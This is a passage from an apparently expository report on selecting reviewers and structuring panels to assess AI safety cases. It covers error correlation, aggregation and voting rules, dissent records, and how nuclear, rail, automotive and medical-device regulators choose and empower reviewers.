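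*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) replaces the assumption of unlimited copies, and some other assumptions, with ones that seem more realistic. It then proves a theorem of the same form in which ability outweighs diversity, so whether ability or diversity matters more in these theorems depends heavily on the assumptions.

Thompson is right that the theorem doesn't help in choosing people, but Grim and colleagues explain the simulation better. Neither the theorem nor the simulation gives a reason to pick reviewers at random or to prefer weak reviewers to strong ones. The simulations do support choosing reviewers whose combined knowledge covers the whole safety case, which is also why the mixed panel does better in the 20-fault example. But most panels are small, and each member's ability matters more in a small group.

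In these models, all the solvers also recognise a better solution as soon as one of them finds it. Reviewers can usually recognise a fault once one of them points it out, but they are much less likely to recognise a better verdict when one of them proposes it.

### Shared errors and the verdict

The Spearman-Brown formula applies only when reviewers' errors are statistically independent. A more general formula allows for shared errors.

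Suppose each of n reviewers estimates the quality of a safety case, and each estimate has an error variance of σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two reviewers, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

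σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the part divided by n shrinks as the panel grows. If ρ is 0.4, five reviewers reduce the error variance to 0.52σ² and ten reduce it to 0.46σ², but no number of reviewers reduces it below 0.4σ². If ρ is 0.1, three reviewers reduce it to 0.4σ², so three people whose mistakes are mostly separate are as accurate as an unlimited number with a moderate tendency to err together.

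Reviewers from the same field tend to make the same mistakes, as the three machine-learning engineers who approved the cyber example did. A former investigator might trust a test score that the engineers would question, but because her background is different, her mistakes are less likely to coincide with theirs.

Choosing reviewers from different fields can't bring ρ down to zero, because they all read the same document. If the developer's test logs are wrong, they will mislead reviewers from every field.

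A mixed panel can be more accurate than a single-field panel even if its members agree less. Suppose two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.6 if they come from the same field and 0.1 if they come from different fields.

| | Four reviewers from one field | Two from each of two fields |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the panel's average | 0.70σ² | 0.45σ² |
| Average squared gap between two members' estimates | 0.80σ² | 1.47σ² |

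The mixed panel's error variance is about a third lower than the other panel's, although the squared difference between its members' assessments is nearly twice as large. An organisation that chose the panel whose members agreed more closely would therefore choose the less accurate one.

This comparison assumes that all four reviewers are equally accurate on their own. If the two reviewers from the second field are worse judges of this safety case, the mixed panel loses some of its advantage. The advantage disappears once their error variance is a little over twice that of the others (a typical error about 46% larger). A panel that gives everyone equal weight should therefore be more selective about whose probabilities it averages than about whose objections it hears, because a weak estimate makes the average worse, while a weak objection only takes time to dismiss.

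Nobody can work out ρ, the correlation between reviewers' errors, from their scores alone, because reviewers may agree only because they made the same error. The quickly resolved questions that a panel could use to check its members' calibration would also help it estimate ρ. If two reviewers are repeatedly overconfident about the same test results, a panel gains little from having both.

Deep knowledge of the developer's methods can also make reviewers' errors more alike. Suppose a specialist uses the same kind of behavioural test as the developer in her own work, and on a 10-point scale she scores safety cases built on such tests 1 point too high on average. Her random errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, so her mean squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. An outsider without this bias but with less knowledge has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a mean squared error of 1.5² = 2.25,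 so the specialist is the better single reviewer.

With four of each, and statistically independent random errors, the order reverses. Averaging reduces the specialists' random error but not their leaning, so their mean squared error is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. The outsiders' is 2.25/4, or about 0.56. Specialists could equally lean the other way, since people who know a method well may be hard on others who use it. In either case, panelists from the same school of thought share the leaning.

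A panel can offset one reviewer's bias by adding another who leans the other way, but only if both are estimating the same thing. Suppose a machine-learning researcher gives a safety case 9 out of 10 and a safety engineer gives it 3, only because they apply different standards. Their average is 6, which neither would defend, and it hides a disagreement the decision-maker needs to know about.

Members of a mixed panel may also have trouble understanding each other's solutions because they see the problem differently. Hong and Page warn of this difficulty, though their model leaves out communication. Specialists also sometimes fail to share what they know. If an investigator notices the missing e-mails but never mentions them, the panel can't use that information.

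## How a panel turns separate judgements into a verdict

A panel makes better use of what its members know if they read the safety case separately, write down their judgements in private, then exchange reasons, revise their judgements, combine them by a rule they chose beforehand, and record any disagreement that remains. A panel that skips a step can lose an objection that one of its members already had.

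### Reading and judging alone

Reading alone lets each reviewer search the safety case before she knows where the others looked, which is why DeepMind's outside reviewers began that way. Each reviewer should also write down the faults she found, her verdict, and her reasons for both before the panel talks. Otherwise she can drift towards the first opinion she hears without noticing.

NIH grant panels only partly follow this rule. Three assigned reviewers study an application in detail and state their scores aloud before the discussion. Afterwards they announce their final scores, and the other members score privately. Any member whose score falls outside the three reviewers' range has to tell the panel. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) reports that members anchor their scores to the ones they have heard. Twelve scores from such a panel therefore reflect far fewer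 than 12 separate judgements. A safety case panel would have the same problem if it divided a long document among its members and then asked everyone to vote on the whole.

### Whether discussion makes verdicts more repeatable

Experiments on whether discussion makes judgements more reliable have had conflicting results. In *Can We Evaluate the Quality of Software Engineering Experiments?* (2010), Kitchenham, Sjøberg and colleagues scored four research papers on a nine-question checklist. The eight researchers were dismayed at how little their scores agreed. They then reread the papers and worked in pairs to settle on joint scores, which were much more reliable. Two pairs produced more reliable scores than eight researchers who had not conferred. But they were reading the papers for the second time, with no time limit, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

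The team then ran a more formal experiment, reported alongside the earlier work in *Three Empirical Studies on the agreement of reviewers* (Kitchenham, Sjøberg and colleagues, 2012). They randomly assigned 48 other researchers to work alone, in pairs or in threes, and gave each person or team an hour to assess one of two papers. Agreement was poor throughout, and worse between teams than between individuals, although the experimenters had expected larger teams to agree more with other teams of the same size.

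The hour had to cover both reading and discussion, and two of the three-person teams complained that it was too short. The eight original reviewers had designed the checklist themselves, but it was new to the participants, and half of the teams criticised it. There were only eight individuals or teams of each size, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that discussion does harm, but it gives good reason to doubt that a rushed discussion helps.

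Discussion also takes time that a panel could spend on another reviewer. Kitchenham and colleagues estimate that a person working alone needed about 35 minutes and a pair about 55. A pair therefore used about 110 minutes of working time, slightly more than the 105 used by three people working separately. They advise starting with three independent reviewers, taking the median score on each criterion, and adding a fourth reviewer or a discussion if the three disagree strongly.

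This advice suits reviewers with similar knowledge. On a mixed panel, the median can discard the only informed score. If two machine-learning engineers score the cyber example 7 and 8 out of 10 and the break-in investigator scores it 2, the median is 7, and it would still be 7 if she had scored it 6.

Discussion can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, assembled 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels and gave each the same pool of 25 grant applications. After discussion, members agreed more with their own panel, but the panels agreed less with one another. Carnes and Pier report a Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, of 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

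The last figure is imprecise, because each panel discussed only the better-scoring half of its applications and several applications reached discussion in just one panel. The contrast is still large, and the researchers have a plausible explanation. NIH reviewers use a nine-point scale with labels such as "exceptional" and "outstanding", but nobody defines how the labels differ. Each panel works out its own meanings as members question whether a colleague's score fits that colleague's comments. Safety case panels that decide during the meeting what counts as "acceptable risk" could diverge in the same way, so a body that runs several panels should give them all the same written definition.

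The formula for shared errors shows how much discussion must improve each reviewer's accuracy to be worthwhile. Suppose four reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.1 before they talk and 0.7 afterwards. If each reviewer's accuracy stays the same, the error variance of their average rises from 0.33σ² to 0.78σ². Discussion then improves the average only if it cuts each reviewer's own error variance by more than 58%. That could easily happen when one member tells the others about an overlooked threat, but it is unlikely when members only hear each other's scores.

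### What only one reviewer knows

No voting rule can recover evidence that a reviewer doesn't share. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* illustrates this with three people judging a suspect, and the same can happen with a safety case. Suppose three reviewers all know two reasons to accept the case: the test scores are low and the access controls are strict. Each also knows one reason to reject it that the others don't. The investigator knows that the threat list is incomplete, the machine-learning engineer has seen the model refuse most of the test puzzles, and the safety engineer has learned that nobody retests the monthly updates. Each reviewer has two reasons to accept and one to reject, so if they weigh the reasons equally, all three vote to accept. If they pooled what they know, they would have three reasons to reject and two to accept.

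In a hidden profile experiment, psychologists give every member of a group some facts that favour a poor option, and scatter the facts that favour the best option among the members. The group could find the best option by sharing these facts, but it often fails to. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, in which these groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The experiments are designed to make first impressions misleading, so the figure would not apply to a panel whose shared evidence points to the right verdict.

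Arithmetic accounts for some of the failure. Suppose each of five members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. The panel then has a 92% chance of hearing a fact that all five know (1 − 0.6⁵), but only a 40% chance of hearing one that a single member knows. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that groups repeat shared arguments more often than unshared ones, and people tend not to correct for the repetition. Enlarging the group from three members to eight typically lengthens discussion of shared facts but doesn't necessarily bring out more unshared ones.

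This matters most for mixed panels, because organisations recruit each member for knowledge the others lack. *Making better decisions in groups* warns that a grant panel drawn from several fields may dwell on whatever everyone can judge, such as the applicant's track record. A safety case panel could likewise spend its meeting on the developer's reputation or the clarity of the document. Some evidence on this point favours mixed groups, though. *Design and evaluation of a clinical competency committee*, which concerns panels that assess trainee doctors, cites research in which mixed groups shared more of the information that not every member already had than groups of similar people did.

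The same paper advises chairs to draw out what only one member knows and to avoid early agreement. The chair can do this by comparing the reviewers' private notes before the meeting, marking every fault that appears in only one set, and opening the discussion with those faults. The reviewer who noted each fault explains it, and someone from another field checks whether the document addresses it. The panel doesn't discuss the verdict until it has gone through all of these faults.

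### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

After hearing new evidence, members need to revise their judgements, or the panel will combine one informed opinion with several outdated ones. Three established methods organise this stage differently.

In the Delphi method, a coordinator sends the same questions to every expert, and the experts answer separately, giving reasons. The coordinator circulates a summary without names, the experts reconsider, and the cycle continues until the answers settle or a fixed number of rounds has passed. The final answer is usually the median. Kitchenham and colleagues list the problems of face-to-face meetings that such methods should reduce: one person dominating, members fearing criticism or staying silent because they think nobody needs their input, and pressure to agree with senior colleagues. However, if the coordinator circulates only the numbers, experts may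 move towards the middle without learning anything.

The evidence on accuracy is moderately good. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments asked students simple questions, which is very different from asking a panel to review a 100-page safety argument.

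The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates but adds an open discussion. Each expert first researches a question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and her confidence that the true answer lies within that range. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names and leads a discussion of the reasons behind them. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up different interpretations of the question, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

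In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. The protocol suits mixed panels because a specialist can explain an unusual estimate during the discussion, before the estimates are averaged.

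Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have done better on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values: one that she thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, about two of the true answers to 20 questions should fall outside her ranges. A well-calibrated expert has less than a one in 100,000 chance of missing ten or more, so an expert who misses ten gets almost no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

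Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared these weights with equal ones in 33 studies. They used most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Cooke's weights scored higher in 26 of the studies on a measure that combined calibration with narrowness. The weighted answers were narrower, but on average somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. For a severe harm, the loss of calibration could outweigh the gain in narrowness, since a narrow range that misses the truth may do more damage than a wide one.

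If a mixed panel's test questions all concern model evaluations, the machine-learning engineer will probably get most of the weight and the investigator very little, even for judgements about the threat list. The panel would need test questions from each field and separate weights for each part of the safety case.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a version of Delphi in which language models replace the experts and assign probabilities to the lowest claims of an argument. They tried it on defeaters in the cyber safety case. They argue that others could reproduce the estimates, and that the reasoning behind them could be easier to inspect than that of human experts. Reproducibility is useful when a developer wants outsiders to check its figures, but rerunning the procedure would also reproduce any mistake that the models share.

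### Combining risk estimates

Once the members have revised their estimates, the rule for combining them can decide the verdict. Suppose three reviewers put the probability of serious misuse within a year at 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 12% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of odds is found by converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the three odds together, taking the cube root and converting the result back to a probability, which gives about 5.8%. If the panel accepts any risk below 10%, it rejects the case under the mean and accepts it under the other two rules.

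The rules also respond very differently to an extreme estimate.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 1%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 5% | 1.3% |

The median does not depend on how worried the most worried reviewer is. With the geometric mean of odds, one reviewer who is far too confident of safety can pull the result down sharply, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. Such a reviewer has less effect on the arithmetic mean, but one alarmist can push it up.

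The mean is the right answer if one reviewer is correct and the panel thinks each is equally likely to be that one. The geometric mean makes more sense if each estimate is a noisy reading of the same evidence, about as likely to be too high as too low on the odds scale. If the 30% came from an investigator who knows about a threat the other two have never considered, neither applies, and the panel should first find out whether she is right and then ask everyone to estimate again. If the reviewers still disagree after that, the mean is the safer default for severe harms. The panel should choose the rule before anyone knows the estimates, so that members can't pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

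### Calculating confidence in the whole argument

A panel could also estimate its confidence in each claim and use those estimates to calculate its confidence in the whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of a cyber argument with seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in every component. They calculated this both by multiplying the seven probabilities and by subtracting the seven doubts (7 × 0.7% = 4.9%) from 100%. The second method is more cautious because it doesn't assume that the claims are statistically independent.

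Confidence falls much further in larger arguments. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives an example in which each claim rests on four others, for four levels. With 99% confidence in each of the 256 claims at the bottom, multiplication leaves less than 8% confidence in the top claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that several separate arguments for the same claim might improve the figures. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence at all, but thought that trying could still improve a safety case.

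The most thorough criticism of such methods is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined 12 techniques and got implausible results from nine by making small changes to the inventors' own examples. They could not test the other three this way because two had no example they could reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

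One technique gave 89% confidence that a system was safe when an assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered her confidence in the list to 0.1%, the confidence in safety fell only to 86%. Another technique gave a safety argument that listed 21 hazards a score of 0.77 out of 1, although the evidence on one hazard was very poor. When the researchers relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. A third technique could give very high marks to a hazard log compiled by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, as long as they worked independently and had records of their training.

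Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Most of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed also distrusted the methods. Graydon and Holloway suggest giving several assessors the same argument to see whether a technique leads them to similar figures, a test that would suit a safety case panel. If the figures are not similar, the technique is not measuring confidence, though it may still be wrong even if the assessors agree.

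Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the techniques probably failed because they combined two jobs. In their own method, reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound and its evidence strong enough, and calculate probabilities only if the argument passes. This would stop a good score on 20 hazards from hiding bad evidence on another. But their reply is a reasonable but untested conjecture, because they had not yet run Graydon and Holloway's examples through their method.

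The result of their method could still depend on how hazards are grouped. If a reviewer is 99% confident about each of 19 hazards, multiplication gives 83% for the group. If the safety case lists the 19 as one hazard, the reviewer may well say 99% again. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to the final figure and recommend the calculation for comparing arguments or finding weak points. A panel can likewise use it to decide which claim to examine next.

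### Majority and veto

Many panels will vote rather than calculate. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of rejecting an unsafe case and a 20% chance of rejecting a sound one, and their errors are statistically independent.

| Rule for rejecting | Unsafe cases rejected | Sound cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70% | 20% |
| At least two of three vote to reject | 78% | 10% |
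| Any one of three can veto | 97% | 49% |
| All three must vote to reject | 34% | 1% |

Majority voting improves on a single reviewer in both columns. A veto catches nearly every unsafe case but blocks almost half of the sound ones. If ten of every 100 cases are unsafe, a veto stops about two more unsafe cases than a majority vote does and blocks about 35 more sound ones. A veto is therefore worth using if accepting an unsafe case is more than about 18 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. That is easy to believe for a model that might help someone cause mass casualties, but not for a minor update to a customer service tool.

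Shared blind spots weaken the veto. Suppose one unsafe case in five has a fault that none of the three reviewers can recognise, and each rejects 87.5% of the other unsafe cases. Each reviewer still rejects 70% of unsafe cases overall, but a veto stops only about 80% of them, compared with 97% when the errors are independent. A veto on a panel of three machine-learning engineers could therefore cause many delays without stopping a model that is good at writing deceptive e-mails.

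A mixed panel can reduce false alarms by letting any member halt approval only if they name a fault and explain why it matters. The case then goes back to the developer for an answer. To use invented rates, if the panel's second look upholds 90% of the objections to unsafe cases and 30% of those to sound ones, the panel rejects about 88% of unsafe cases and 15% of sound ones. Unlike counting votes, this procedure also ensures that someone checks a specialist's reasons before two colleagues who missed the fault can outvote her.

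### Recording dissent

A combined verdict can hide one member's serious objection. An average risk estimate of 12% might mean that all three reviewers said 12%, or that they said 1%, 5% and 30%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out how they understand the system, how they assess the case and what they have decided. A dissenting member's reasons belong in that statement, in her own words.

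Kitchenham and colleagues describe a procedure from their earlier study that builds dissent into the review. Three people assess a paper separately, two of them agree on a joint assessment, and they then compare it with the third person's. The earlier study found this "consensus and minority report" slightly more reliable than the median of three separate assessments.

The record should also include each member's first private judgement and anything that changed her mind. If two reviewers raised their estimates from 5% to 25% after the investigator described a missing threat, the decision-maker can check the threat. If they lowered them from 25% to 5% after a senior colleague spoke, and neither can name a new fact, their first estimates may deserve more weight than their final ones. A dissenter can make her objection easier to settle by stating what evidence would satisfy her. In the cyber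 example, she might vote to reject until someone outside the company has tested how many employees the model's e-mails deceive.

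## How regulated engineering industries select reviewers

In industries that have reviewed safety for decades, the company responsible for a system usually chooses the first reviewers, within limits set by law or a standard. These reviewers can criticise a project, but normally only a regulator can stop it. Nuclear power, railways, carmaking and medical devices differ mainly in how reviewers prove their competence and how independent of the developer they must be.

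### Three layers of review in British nuclear power

Three sets of reviewers can assess a British nuclear safety case. The licensee, the company that holds the site licence, has its own independent assessors and a nuclear safety committee. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may then assess the case before allowing the work to go ahead.

ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, last revised in March 2026, sets out the rules for the committee. The licensee appoints at least seven members, and at least five must attend each meeting, including one who is independent of the licensee's operation. The licensee sends ONR each member's qualifications, current posts and experience, and must remove anyone ONR objects to. It also needs ONR's approval for the committee's terms of reference. For the committee at Sizewell C, a new power station, ONR (2025) checked the terms and the proposed members'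 experience before recommending approval.

Together, the members must be able to advise on any matter the licensee is likely to refer to them, and the membership should change as the site moves from construction to operation to decommissioning. The attendance rule weakens this coverage a little. If each of seven members covers a different field and only five attend, each specialist has a two in seven chance (29%) of being absent, assuming all are equally likely to miss the meeting.

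A member counts as independent only if she gains nothing from the licensee except her committee fees. Employees, directors, contractors and consultants don't qualify, but retired staff can, though not as the only independent member. The minimum number of independent members is low, since six of the seven members could be on the licensee's payroll. But ONR expects a suitable balance and asks licensees to choose insiders who feel able to challenge their own company.

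The committee only advises. ONR tells licensees not to make it approve safety cases, because that could undermine its advisory role. The committee can still call a case inadequate and recommend that management reject it. If management overrules advice and doing so could seriously affect safety or compliance with the licence, it has to tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. The committee can't stop a project itself, but this requirement puts its serious objections before ONR, which has that power. Management can set aside lesser objections without notifying ONR, although they should appear in the minutes, which ONR receives within 14 days.

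Other staff check safety cases in detail. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) defines independence as freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. An assessor should not manage the activity she is judging, have a vested interest in it, or have helped develop the idea. The last condition bars an expert from reviewing a safety case she helped repair, which is why ONR wants a clear separation between the people who advise managers and the people who challenge them.

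The challengers report to the most senior safety director, through whom they have access to the board. They can advise managers to halt an activity. ONR also looks for arrangements under which managers need the challengers' agreement before taking a significant step, such as bringing a new plant into service. Such arrangements give the challengers, who are the licensee's own employees, more power over a project than the licensee's safety committee has.

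### The regulator's inspectors

ONR employs civil engineers, software specialists and other experts as inspectors. One project or site inspector is responsible for deciding whether to give permission, and specialist inspectors assess the parts of the safety case in their fields. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, asks each inspector to consider beforehand whether she is qualified for the agreed scope or needs other advice. Contractors can contribute technical work but can't make regulatory decisions.

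Dallas also tells inspectors to use regulations and established good practice to work out what a safety case ought to cover before they read it, and then to compare the document with their expectations. Dallas recommends this because it reveals omissions, which are often the most serious shortcomings. In the cyber example, an investigator who wrote her own list of threats before opening the developer's would be much more likely to notice that deceptive e-mails were missing.

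Inspectors rarely assess a whole safety case. They read the main claims broadly and then take samples, mostly from areas that are new, uncertain or especially important. Dallas describes "deep thin slice" sampling, in which an inspector follows a narrow topic through several layers of references to the underlying evidence. If time is short, she should take fewer samples rather than make each one shallower.

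When inspectors check whether a plant matches its paperwork, three or four samples are generally enough. Samples this small work well for finding widespread weaknesses. If half of a plant's maintenance records are faulty, a random sample of four has a 94% chance of including at least one faulty record (1 − 0.5⁴). If only one in ten is faulty, the chance falls to 34%. Sampling is therefore a good way to test whether a developer works carefully, but it is unlikely to find a single threat missing from a safety case.

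The inspectors have much more power than the licensee's committee. If a safety case has major inadequacies, ONR can withhold permission. If the licensee wrote that case to justify keeping a plant running, ONR can direct the licensee to shut the plant down.

### The American reactor committee

The United States has a standing panel that advises the nuclear regulator rather than the company. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoints up to 15 committee members for four-year terms. The committee reviews safety studies and reactor licence applications, but the NRC makes the decisions.

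The law sets a maximum size for the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) but doesn't list required disciplines. NRC's *ACRS Membership*, as it stood in 2024, lists expertise in nuclear engineering, risk assessment, chemistry, plant operations, severe accidents, metallurgy, digital control systems, the flow of heat and water, and mechanical, civil and electrical engineering. The committee hires consultants for specific questions. Members can normally serve up to three terms, or 12 years, and can review many applications in that time.

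The committee is now losing some of its work. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* explains that in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on what is "unique, novel and noteworthy". The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* describes the resulting rule, which the NRC published on 17 November 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The committee, which has had nine members over the past year, would need at least seven. The NRC would no longer have to refer licence renewal applications to it. The committee would also no longer regularly review the agency's safety research, and its reviews would exclude physical security and threat assessment.

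NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues that the change puts the members' expertise "where it matters most" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This is a reasonable way to use a small panel, since a committee that examines everything has less time for a new kind of reactor. The direct savings are small, though, and the NRC estimates them at under $400,000 a year. Democrats in Congress have objected to a bill that would also limit the committee's independent reviews (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has asked the NRC what part the committee played in its wider revision of the rules.

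If a panel reviews only novel issues, somebody must first decide which issues are routine, and that judgement can be wrong. Gao, Karpati and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System*, recall that the safety analysis for the Three Mile Island reactor treated a small coolant leak as less serious than a large one. The small leak turned out to have worse results. A panel that reviewed only novel issues before the 1979 accident might well have skipped this one because it seemed routine.

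### Accredited assessors on European railways

European railways rely less on a regulator's judgement of each reviewer. Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a company such as a train operator, track owner or manufacturer that plans a significant change to the railway must have an assessment body examine how it has managed the risks. The company decides whether a change is significant by considering factors such as how bad a failure could be and how novel and complex the change is.

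Unless EU or national law has already designated an assessment body, the company appoints its own, which must be accredited or officially recognised. An accreditor checks the body against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection organisations. The assessors also need competence in risk management, in safety and quality management systems, and in the parts of the railway that the change affects, so a body accredited to assess signalling isn't automatically qualified to assess train brakes.

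The assessment body can be part of the same company, as long as its assessors are independent of the work they judge. It reports to the company, which decides how to use the conclusions. The company has to justify in writing any disagreement with the report. The company then signs a declaration that it has reduced all the identified risks to an acceptable level. The assessment body therefore cannot veto a change, but some changes also need authorisation from a public authority, which can refuse it.

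Accreditation is useful because it stops a company under time pressure from hiring a friendly consultant with no relevant experience. But it does little to stop a company from choosing the most lenient of several accredited bodies. Accreditation shows that a body has suitable staff and procedures, but it doesn't show that the body finds a high share of the faults in a safety case.

### Independence that rises with the danger

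Having an outside organisation review every small component would be expensive, so some standards require reviewers to be more independent as the danger grows. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At higher levels, the safety system must be more reliable because more depends on it. The table gives the main requirements from the 2010 edition, with failure rates for systems that operate continuously.

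| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Independent person |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Independent person or department |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Independent department or organisation |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Independent organisation |

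An independent person can work alongside the developers if she isn't responsible for the work she assesses. An independent department is separate from the departments that do that work. An independent organisation has separate management and resources, though it can belong to the same corporate group if the separation is real.

At levels 2 and 3, the more distant assessor is more appropriate if the developer has little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new. This is sensible because developers of a familiar system have past failures to learn from, whereas developers of a new one are more likely to have untested assumptions. But an independent organisation that has never worked with the technology may be worse at finding faults than a well-informed colleague from another department.

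Carmakers use a related scheme in ISO 26262, which covers failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades hazards from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. At grade A, the standard does not require the overall functional safety assessment to be independent. At grade B, it recommends an assessment by someone who did not do the work. At grade C, the assessor must come from outside the team and have a different immediate boss. At grade D, the assessor must also be independent of the responsible department's management, resources and authority to release the product.

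Even grade D allows the assessor to work for the carmaker, unlike level 4 of IEC 61508, although the two scales don't measure quite the same thing. Under both standards, the assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection, and the company decides whether to release the product. A regulator or customer may insist on a favourable assessment, but the assessor has no legal power of her own.

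UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, is closer to the review of an AI safety case. It requires the developer to write a safety case for the whole product, including any machine learning, and to have it independently assessed. The assessor can work for the developer, if sufficiently separate from the development team, or come from outside. Because the standard leaves much of the argument to the developer, the assessor has to judge whether the reasoning covers the hazards, not just check a fixed set of tests. Unless a law or contract requires the standard, the developer can launch the product without meeting it.

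### Medical device panels

Panels of outside specialists advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on some medical devices, especially new and risky ones. The FDA appoints the members and chooses most of the devices they consider. By law, a device panel needs varied expertise in fields such as clinical medicine, engineering and the biological and physical sciences. It also has a consumer representative and an industry representative, who can speak but can't vote.

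The voting members usually vote separately on whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe, whether there is reasonable assurance that it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The chair votes only to break a tie. The agency learns more from separate votes than from a single vote on approval, because a panel that thinks a heart valve works well but isn't safe enough has a different objection from one that doubts it works. The members also discuss the device in public and explain their votes, so the agency also hears the minority's reasons.

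Federal law bars a member of an FDA advisory panel from taking part in a decision that affects her financial interests or those of her close family or employer. The FDA can grant a waiver if its need for her expertise outweighs the conflict, but it must disclose the waiver. Waivers exist because the surgeon who knows most about an implant may have helped its manufacturer test it. Barring her removes a possible bias but may leave the panel without anyone who has used the device.

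The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees' votes. The clearest figures on how often it does are for drugs. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021*, found that the agency's actions matched 88% of the votes. When the question was whether to approve a new drug, the agency approved 97% of those that won a favourable vote and about a third of those that didn't. Device panels may differ, because their members, questions and evidence are different.

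These percentages measure how often the FDA agreed with the panels, not how often the panels were right. The FDA may have agreed because the panels persuaded it, or because it reached the same conclusion independently from the same evidence. A panel can also be useful when the agency rejects its advice, if its objections lead to a warning label or another study.

The table compares the industries on the four questions that matter most when choosing reviewers.

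| Review | Who appoints the reviewers | Competence they need | Separation from the developer | Can they stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear safety committee | Licensee, but ONR can remove members | Enough combined experience for every matter referred to them | At least one member with no other benefit from the licensee | No, but the licensee must report rejected advice |
| UK licensee's own assessors | Licensee | Suitable qualifications and experience | Outside the management of the work | Sometimes, at agreed stages |
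| UK nuclear inspectors | ONR | Qualified for the agreed scope | Separate public body | Yes, through ONR |
| US reactor committee | NRC | A range of engineering and scientific fields | Advises the regulator, not the applicant | No |
| EU railway assessment body | Usually the company making the change | Accreditation or official recognition | Inside or outside the company, but independent of the work | No, but an authority may refuse authorisation |
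| IEC 61508 | Organisation responsible for the work | Competence suited to the system | Independent person, department or organisation | No |
| ISO 26262 | Carmaker or supplier | Competence in functional safety | Rises from another person to outside the department | No |
| UL 4600 | Developer | Competence to assess the safety case | Inside or outside the company, but independent of the work | No |
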